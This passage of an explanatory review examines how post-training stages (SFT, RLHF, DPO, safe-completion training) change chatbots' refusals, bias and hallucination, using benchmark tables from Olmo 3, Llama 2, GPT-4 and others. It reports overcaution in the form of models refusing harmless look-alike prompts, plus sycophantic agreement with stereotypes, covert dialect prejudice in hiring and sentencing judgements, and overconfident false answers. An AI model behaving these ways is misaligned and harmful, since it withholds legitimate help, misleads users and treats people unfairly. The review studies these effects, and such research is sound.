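OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* helped shape the early impression that this training had made chatbots safer. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. The 82% is a relative figure, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

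The 82% figure also compares two different products. GPT-4 had a new and more capable base model, and OpenAI had removed some sexual content from its pretraining data. Its post-training combined SFT and RLHF with an extra reward from GPT-4 classifiers, which checked whether the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The figure reflects the combined effect of all these changes. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that a model could become overly cautious after RLHF, refusing innocuous requests or hedging too much.

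Meta's *Llama 2* report, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, compares base models with the chat models built on them. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic statements about minority groups, the share of toxic output fell from 24.6% for the largest base model to 0.01% for its chat version. Post-training consisted of SFT with safety examples, RLHF with a separate reward model for safety, and a step that trained the model to answer as if it had been given a safety prompt. Because the comparison covers all three steps together, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

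One experiment in the report comes closer to isolating the effect of preference data. Touvron and colleagues held the helpfulness data constant at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose, and the helpfulness score stayed roughly level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which had also set the target for training, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. False refusals became more frequent as the safety data grew. They stayed rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

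### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Outsiders can use released checkpoints to make measurements that the 2023 reports did not include. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Seven of them form two branches from the same base model. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Each branch went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They collected one answer per prompt, for 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. For the first two columns of figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answer.

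| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

The unsafe response rate falls from the base model to the SFT checkpoint by far too much to be due to chance. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct branch's unsafe answers drop from 170 to 13. The rate then rises with DPO in both branches, on both sets of prompts and under both judges.

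Some of these later changes amount to very few prompts. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct branch gives 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 at the end. Latif and colleagues ran the SFT checkpoint a second time with identical settings and got 17, so the difference between the SFT checkpoint and the final model is no bigger than the difference between two runs of the same checkpoint. The increase of 10 after DPO is less than two standard errors, so it is suggestive at most.

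The AILuminate results are clearer. The Instruct branch gave about 58 unsafe answers after SFT, 107 after DPO and about 118 in the final model. A repeat run of the SFT checkpoint gave about 65. If the 1,200 prompts are a fair sample of such requests, the rise from SFT to the final model is more than four standard errors. In the Think branch, DPO added about 52 unsafe answers, or nearly three standard errors. SORRY-Bench, scored with its own judge, also shows a clear increase of about 10 points for the Instruct branch, while repeat runs differed by half a point. So the final Instruct model probably complies with more harmful requests than its SFT checkpoint did, although it remains far safer than the base model.

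The five remaining checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. Their unsafe response rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3%, for a version trained on following instructions, to 55.7%, for one trained on general tasks. The base model's rate is 39.0%, so reinforcement learning can raise or lower this rate substantially, depending on what it rewards.

Olmo 3's results are limited evidence about human feedback because models, not human raters, supplied the preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues built many of the pairs from one answer by a large Qwen model and one by a much smaller Qwen model, and treated the large model's answer as better. Training on these labels rewards whatever distinguishes the large model's answers, which may be detail or competence and need not be caution. The rise after DPO is therefore evidence about this recipe, but little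 evidence about what would have happened if human raters had been asked to put harmlessness first.

Latif and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so their figures can't show whether the later stages made Olmo 3 less careful with harmful requests or just less likely to refuse in general. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested both kinds of request on the SFT and final versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On XSTest, a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, over-refusal fell from 10.4% (26 prompts) to 3.2% (8 prompts). It also fell on three other English tests of the same kind. On harmless English prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues had adapted from harmful ones, it fell from 45.5% to 12.9%, while the unsafe response rate on the matching harmful prompts rose from zero to 2.2%. The later stages seem to have made the model readier to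 answer in general, which helped with harmless requests and hurt a little with harmful ones. But on OR-Bench, a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 52.5%.

### Whether preference training adds anything after SFT

Neuwinger and colleagues also compared training stages across several model families and concluded that safety is "largely acquired at the instruction-tuning stage". In most of their comparisons, that stage covers all the training between the base model and the finished assistant, including preference training. For a few families they also tested the developer's SFT checkpoint. Most of the improvement in Apertus, an open Swiss model, came during SFT. Its unsafe response rate on a multilingual set of harmful prompts fell from 12.2% to 1.7% after SFT and to 0.7% by the end of training. Olmo 3 improved only in the stages after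 SFT. Its rate on the same prompts was 5.7% for the base model, 6.8% after SFT and 2.1% at the end. Olmo's SFT may have taught refusals mainly in English, which could explain why it didn't lower the rate on multilingual prompts.

SFT does not automatically produce refusals either. After general instruction training on 291,000 examples, the Brazilian model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues then gave it a second round of SFT with examples of refusals, and it refused 97% of harmful requests.

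Across the project, which covers two generations of the model, they had also tried DPO three times, and none of the attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In the most instructive attempt, the preferred answers were refusals and the rejected ones were harmful answers the model had written. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every pair, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

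Both can be true because the DPO loss rewards only the change in an answer's probability from the starting model, however improbable the answer was to begin with. Menezes and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, and the average reward for the preferred refusals reached 0.85, so the refusals had become roughly $e^{8.5}$, or 5,000, times as likely as before. If an answer starts at one in a billion and becomes 5,000 times as likely, a user will still practically never see it. The result shows that a developer's training curves are no evidence that behaviour changed. It doesn't show that DPO can't teach refusal, because the study used a model of 1.7 billion parameters, few preference pairs and 16 test prompts.

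In other small experiments, DPO did change refusals, but not always in the same direction. Zbib and colleagues applied it after SFT with 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful preference pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless requests and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones. Llama 3 8B's rose from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless requests and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used only 465 pairs, and refusals fell slightly, from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless prompts that look harmful and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic prompts.

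DPO did best where the preference pairs targeted errors that remained after SFT. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, then built preference pairs from the models' own responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT cut the unsafe response rate on translated harmful prompts from 15.9% to 1.7% but raised over-refusal from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO then lowered over-refusal to 5.3%, with the unsafe response rate at 2.0%. For Olmo 3, SFT raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 28.4%, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8%. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Hausa, where DPO lowered over-refusal to 11% and the models still refused every harmful prompt.

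The composition of Neuwinger and colleagues' data helps explain this pattern. Of their 58,272 preference pairs for Apertus, 91% concerned harmless requests. Most harmful requests produced no pair because the model never complied with them after SFT, so there was no bad answer to reject. When SFT has already removed most unsafe answers, preference training on the model's own output has few of them left to correct, but much more over-refusal. Researchers who measure only unsafe answers will then conclude that preference training did nothing.

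### Over-refusal as a cost of safety training

XSTest and OR-Bench are the two standard tests of over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Cui, Chiang and colleagues used language models to generate OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts in 2024, so it covers far more cases, but it is much less certain that each prompt is safe. When Neuwinger and colleagues ran their judge over OR-Bench, it classed about 20% of the prompts as harmful, so even a perfect model would refuse some of them. Human raters agreed only 65% of the time that the team's own supposedly harmless prompts were harmless. Changes in over-refusal therefore deserve more weight than its absolute level.

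Whether partial refusals count as refusals also affects the result. Most of the extra over-refusal that Neuwinger and colleagues found after SFT disappears if only outright refusals are counted, because the models had mostly hedged or answered in part.

Recent work on the causes of over-refusal has looked mainly at SFT. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts. Over-refusal of harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", passed 20%, and the two rates rose together throughout training. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how similarly the prompts affect the model's weights. A training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for another, roughly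 in proportion to that similarity. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes were similar by this measure and remained so during SFT. Even a request to describe how a hurricane forms had a refusal probability of about 10% for part of the training.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute some refusals of safe prompts to the wording of the refusals used in training. Safety examples typically open with a stock apology, followed by an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained base models on the same examples with and without the apology. With it, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, and declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Without it, the model answered 71%. Removing the apology left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanations also named the specific thing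 that made the request harmful, the model answered 80% of the safe prompts. A model can easily learn to associate a stock apology with words like "blow up", but it has to fit an explanation to the request.

The mix of training examples also affects over-refusal. Menezes and colleagues at first drew about 11% of their safety training from general data, and their model refused half of a small set of harmless requests. Raising that share to nearly half cut over-refusal to 24%, and adding more examples of helping people in a crisis cut it to 12%.

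These experiments used no preference training, so over-refusal is not specific to RLHF. It can appear whenever a model is trained on many refusals and too few harmless requests that look like the refused ones.

### From refusing to answering safely

Developers have also changed what they want a model to do. OpenAI described one such change in August 2025 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which presents a method it used for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained models to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. That approach works badly for dual-use questions, where the user's intent is unclear and the same information could help a student or an attacker.

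Safe-completion training scores the model's answer. It penalises content that breaks the safety policy, more heavily when the potential harm is greater, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A model can score well by answering in full, giving general information without the dangerous details, or declining and offering an alternative. OpenAI reports that the method made models safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. It compared GPT-5 with the older o3, which differs in many other ways, but it also ran controlled experiments on the training method, so its results are stronger evidence than the GPT-4 figures. They are evidence for preference training in the broad sense, where the judgements come from written policies and models. Neuwinger and colleagues have since included a similar category in their training data, for requests that should get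 a useful answer without the transferable harmful details.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of a model trained this way. A safe partial answer contains no refusal, so a search for refusal phrases counts it as compliance, and a fall in refusals may look like a loss of safety. The same error can occur in the training data. Lyu and Rahmani's labelling rules for their preference pairs class any substantive answer as harmful if the request is on a sensitive topic and asks for a method or steps. The rules do not distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative, so a model trained on such labels would learn to prefer a flat refusal to a safe completion.

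## Measuring whether bias changed

People use the word "bias" for several different behaviours, five of which matter here. The same training can improve one while making another worse.

| Kind of bias | Example | What a test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Asked whether people from some group are lazy, the model answers yes | How often the model agrees with such statements |
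| Stereotyped guesses | Told that a doctor and a nurse argued because she was late, the model assumes that the nurse was late | The model's guesses when the text doesn't settle the answer |
| Unequal treatment | The model rates a job applicant lower for writing in a dialect or having a particular name | Judgements of two texts that differ only in that cue |
| Political lean | The model writes a strong essay for one party's policy and a weak one for the other's | Answers to mirrored requests from left and right |
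| Whose opinions the model voices | On immigration, the model's answers resemble the views of one part of the public | The model's answers and opinion polls, or its stances before and after training |

InstructGPT's developers ran a test close to the second kind in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues gave the model pairs of sentences designed to reveal bias and measured how probable it found each one. A model with no bias should have no preference. They scored this with entropy:

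$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of probability that goes to one sentence of the pair. The entropy is 1 bit when the model splits the probability evenly and 0.72 bits when it splits it 80 to 20. By this measure InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it scored as more biased when the prompt told it to be respectful. But the entropy is also 0.72 bits if the 80% goes to the sentence that contradicts the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed models had become more certain of their answers, stereotyped or not. The result shows no improvement, but it isn't good evidence of more prejudice.

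The results on toxic language also depended on the prompt. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as toxic without that instruction, and much more toxic when asked to be. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions about tone without changing its default tone much.

### Five outcomes on four small models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured bias and four other outcomes at each stage of training. Their four base models were Llama-7B and three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which crowdworkers chose between two answers. They first used SFT to train each model to imitate the chosen answers. From that checkpoint, they ran PPO with a reward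 model and, separately, DPO.

| Outcome | Test | Change from the base model | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agrees with | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Mostly at SFT |
| Moral judgement | Share of 983 wrong actions the model says are not wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | At SFT, then further with PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of each opening | Negligible | Slightly up at SFT, then down |
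| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% on average | Mostly at SFT |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals details it was told to keep private | Up 12% on average | Mostly with PPO and DPO |

Only moral judgement clearly improved. The toxicity result shows how the two training stages can have opposite effects. A commercial classifier rated 5.7% of the winning answers in the training data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the losing ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the winning answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO also use the contrast with the losing answers, which were more often toxic, and this brings toxicity back down.

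The stereotype score more than doubled, but most of the increase came during SFT, before PPO or DPO began. The result is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning, despite the paper's title. Preference data could still have contributed, because the SFT examples were the answers crowdworkers had preferred. SFT on answers written or checked for fairness might have had a different effect.

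### Agreeing with stereotypes or agreeing with everything

Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more likely to agree with whatever a user claims, a tendency known as sycophancy. Their test can't confirm this because it contains stereotypes but no reversed versions of them.

Suppose a model answers yes to 80% of stereotypes and also to 80% of their opposites. For example, it might agree in one conversation that people from some town are bad drivers and in another that they are good drivers. It must contradict itself on at least 60% of the pairs, since the two yes-rates add up to 160%. A second model answers yes to 80% of the stereotypes but only 10% of the opposites. Both models score 0.8 on a test like Li and colleagues', but only the second agrees with stereotypes more often than with their opposites. Subtracting the yes-rate for opposites from the yes-rate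 for stereotypes shows this difference, giving 0 points for the first model and 70 for the second.

The same tendency to say yes could inflate the one good result. Every action in the moral-judgement test was wrong, and the prompt asked whether it was wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would look both more prejudiced and more ethical. To rule this out, a tester would have to include harmless actions and check whether the model called those wrong too.

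A general tendency to say yes probably doesn't fully explain the results. After training, the models agreed with more than 80% of the stereotypes but called at most about 62% of the wrong actions wrong, so they weren't saying yes at the same rate to everything. Truthfulness also fell on a multiple-choice test, which a tendency to say yes wouldn't explain. The tendency could still account for much of the rise in stereotype agreement. Even then, the behaviour wouldn't be harmless, because a user who asks whether a stereotype is true would still be told that it is.

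All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026 chatbots. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, citing earlier work in which larger models were not inherently more trustworthy, but that expectation still has to be tested. The dataset is a more serious limit, because the crowdworkers were choosing helpful or harmless answers in general and nobody had asked them to watch for stereotypes.

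Many of their choices were also between two bad answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random tenth of the winning answers in the harmless part of the dataset, about 4,200 conversations. Only 11.8% were refusals for safety reasons or explanations of why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse.

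Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small models on this dataset, using SFT and then DPO, and found a different bias. Their GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for young people and 20% for older people. Some groups, such as Muslims and Jews, come up more often in the part of the dataset where crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful answers. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals fell for almost all the groups, so the imbalance in the data seems to have caused part of the problem. They counted refusals by searching for phrases, which also picked up confused apologies, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between groups.

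A single dataset can make small models both agree with stereotypes about a group and refuse harmless questions about it, so a test for only one of these problems would miss the other.

### Dialect, where open and hidden bias came apart

The best-known evidence that preference training hides bias comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers gave models short texts in African American English and in Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked what a person who says this tends to be like and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They called bias measured this way covert because they never mentioned race in the prompt. To measure overt bias, they asked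 the models about African Americans directly.

Crowdworkers had rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For GPT-3, the adjectives most associated with African Americans averaged −0.22 when the question was direct and −1.15 when the only cue was dialect. For GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the averages were 1.05 and −1.03. The overt stereotypes had become clearly positive, while the covert ones had barely moved. (The *Nature* text prints the first figure without its minus sign. The negative value is in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), and fits the reported test statistic.)

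The gap between the overt and covert scores therefore grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points, almost entirely because the overt score improved. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. They also write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but they found no significant change in its strength when they compared GPT-3 directly with GPT-3.5. That comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

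It is also a comparison between two product releases. GPT-3.5 here means text-davinci-003, which differs from GPT-3 in more than human feedback, and the study had no SFT checkpoint to test. Larger models showed the same split, with less overt and more covert prejudice than smaller ones. Human feedback is therefore one plausible cause of the split, but not the only one.

The bias affected decisions as well as adjectives. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

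Hofmann and colleagues think this happens because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Reward models, which score answers during training, may make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that a study by Mire and colleagues, *Rejected Dialects* (2025), found reward models about 4% less accurate, on average, on texts close to African American English, and that the models often gave such texts lower scores. These findings don't show how much of that preference ends up in a finished chatbot.

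### Newer models and the difference between names and dialect

Dialect bias has persisted in newer products. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) covers 19 models tested between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about texts that had the same content in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30 percentage points on average. Sixteen were also less likely to call the writer intelligent, and the average gap was 18 points. The largest gap, 77 points, was for "professional tone", but that question is partly about formality, so it is weaker evidence of prejudice against the writer.

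In another test, Törnberg changed only the first names in short biographies. Every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, and people with Arab names by 8 points. On the same question, the models marked down writers whose dialect identified them as Black. But 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average.

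He suggests that instruction tuning corrected the bias auditors look for most, discrimination by name in hiring, but not the less visible kind. That fits the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found, but he tested no base models, so the difference between names and dialect could have existed before post-training. His dialect test also used only 35 pairs of texts, which he wrote using a list of grammatical features. It is related to the experiment in *Nature*, which measured word probabilities on thousands of real tweets, but does not replicate it.

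Other work supports this, with some reservations. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which alignment reduced explicit stereotyping but left the underlying associations in place. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when the model rated both versions of a text together than when it rated single texts. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) set out to replicate the dialect test and notes that the test's robustness across model families and prompts is still uncertain. The direction of the bias is well supported, but its size depends heavily on how the model is asked.

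### Political lean in finished products

Early research compared models' answers with public opinion polls to see whose opinions the models voiced, as in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). More recent tests examine how chatbots handle political requests. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias when popular models discussed contentious topics. Prompting could move many of the models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. A prompt can therefore change a model's apparent lean without further training.

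Developers have commercial reasons to show that their products are neutral. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), an order from President Trump requires companies that do business with the US government to keep their chatbots free from political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both published bias measurements in autumn 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. Among the older models, o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) scored worst, and the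 GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions increased bias more than strongly worded conservative ones. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations. If 1 response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

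Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides of an issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A pair counted as even-handed if the model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
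| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt instructed it to be even-handed in the way the test rewards, and Anthropic found that system prompts can change the results noticeably. The five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore come from the prompt, the training or both. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers. Its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of individual judgements, which is reassuring, but the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

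Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that match written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This is preference training in the broad sense, and it targeted the behaviour being tested. But Anthropic gives no score for the same model without this training. OpenAI also compares only finished models, so we can't tell from either company's results whether preference training made a chatbot more politically neutral.

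### When a model acquires its stances

To find out when a model's stances appear, researchers have to train it themselves and test it during training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define drift as the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage.

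SFT changed stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and almost all of the increase came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

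Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model, to two common preference datasets: UltraFeedback and the helpful-and-harmless data that Li and colleagues had used. They conclude that this caused "minimal to no value drift", because the winning and losing answers usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. However, on UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 that Alpaca had produced for immigration. Most of the other changes were much smaller, so common preference data usually moved stances less than SFT did.

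To see whether the data or the method was keeping stances from changing, the researchers built 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. When the opposing answer was always preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference training, at least with DPO, can therefore change a model's stances considerably when the judgements consistently favour one side.

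Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights, so some of DPO's apparent strength may come from larger changes. The settings are still realistic, because the researchers followed published recommendations for each method.

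Bhatia and colleagues note that SFT also played the larger role in a later experiment on Gemini's safety behaviour. In their own experiment, however, the SFT data already carried the effects of OpenAI's preference training. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca's from text-davinci-003, both of which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% gave a balanced discussion. The new models learned that reticence through SFT, but the answers they copied may have been reticent because of OpenAI's preference training.

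## Measuring whether hallucination changed

A chatbot that has learned to say little about politics may still answer factual questions it has no information about. Hallucination means stating a falsehood as fact. Testers measure at least four different things that people often treat as a single "hallucination rate", and training can improve one while making another worse.

### Four measures and an invented example

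The error rate on answered questions is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, excluding questions it declined. Fabrication from a supplied text is how often a summary or answer contains details that aren't in the user's document. Willingness to say "I don't know" is the share of questions the model declines for lack of knowledge. Declining helps only if the model would have got most of those questions wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

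In most tests, confidence means the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which users don't see. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An error of 20% means that confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

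Suppose a developer trains a model further in two different ways, then tests the original and both new versions on 100 factual questions and a set of documents to summarise. The figures are invented.

| | Starting model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 63 | 27 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Error rate on answered questions | 25% | 30% | 10% |
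| Average confidence in its answers | 75% | 95% | 60% |
| Summaries with invented details | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Version A gets the most questions right and invents details in half as many summaries, so the developer could truthfully report progress. But it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers as the starting model, and its confidence is 95% when only 70% of its answers are right. Version B has the lowest error rate because it declines most questions. It gets 18 fewer right than the starting model, and it is underconfident about the ones it answers.

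### InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT fabricated less than GPT-3. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The InstructGPT paper also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common myths, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

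OpenAI had told its raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories.

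These comparisons are with GPT-3, so they include the effect of SFT, which can matter a lot for truthfulness. In the small models that Li and colleagues trained, truthfulness fell, mostly during SFT.

### GPT-4, more factual and less calibrated

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. But two charts in the same report, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that its calibration got worse. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence in its chosen answer closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly poorer after reinforcement learning.

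The loss that developers use in pretraining explains why calibration starts out good. Suppose that among many similar questions, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives A a probability of $p$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p$ is exactly 0.7. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, because the best strategy is to report the true probabilities. SFT uses the same loss.

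Maximising a reward can instead make the model overconfident. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55. The model's probability of answering A then rises from 70% to more than 99%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Its best guess hasn't changed, but its confidence is no longer a good indicator of whether the guess is right.

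*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this explanation on the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Although this test covers only one model lineage, it is stronger evidence about preference training than the GPT-4 charts, which compare a pretrained model with one that had gone through all of post-training.

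Calibration doesn't always get worse after pretraining. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning models that take both images and text improved their calibration on more datasets than it harmed. A new product can also be better calibrated than the one it replaces, even if post-training made its calibration somewhat worse. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions with an average confidence of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence.

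### Repairing the confidence

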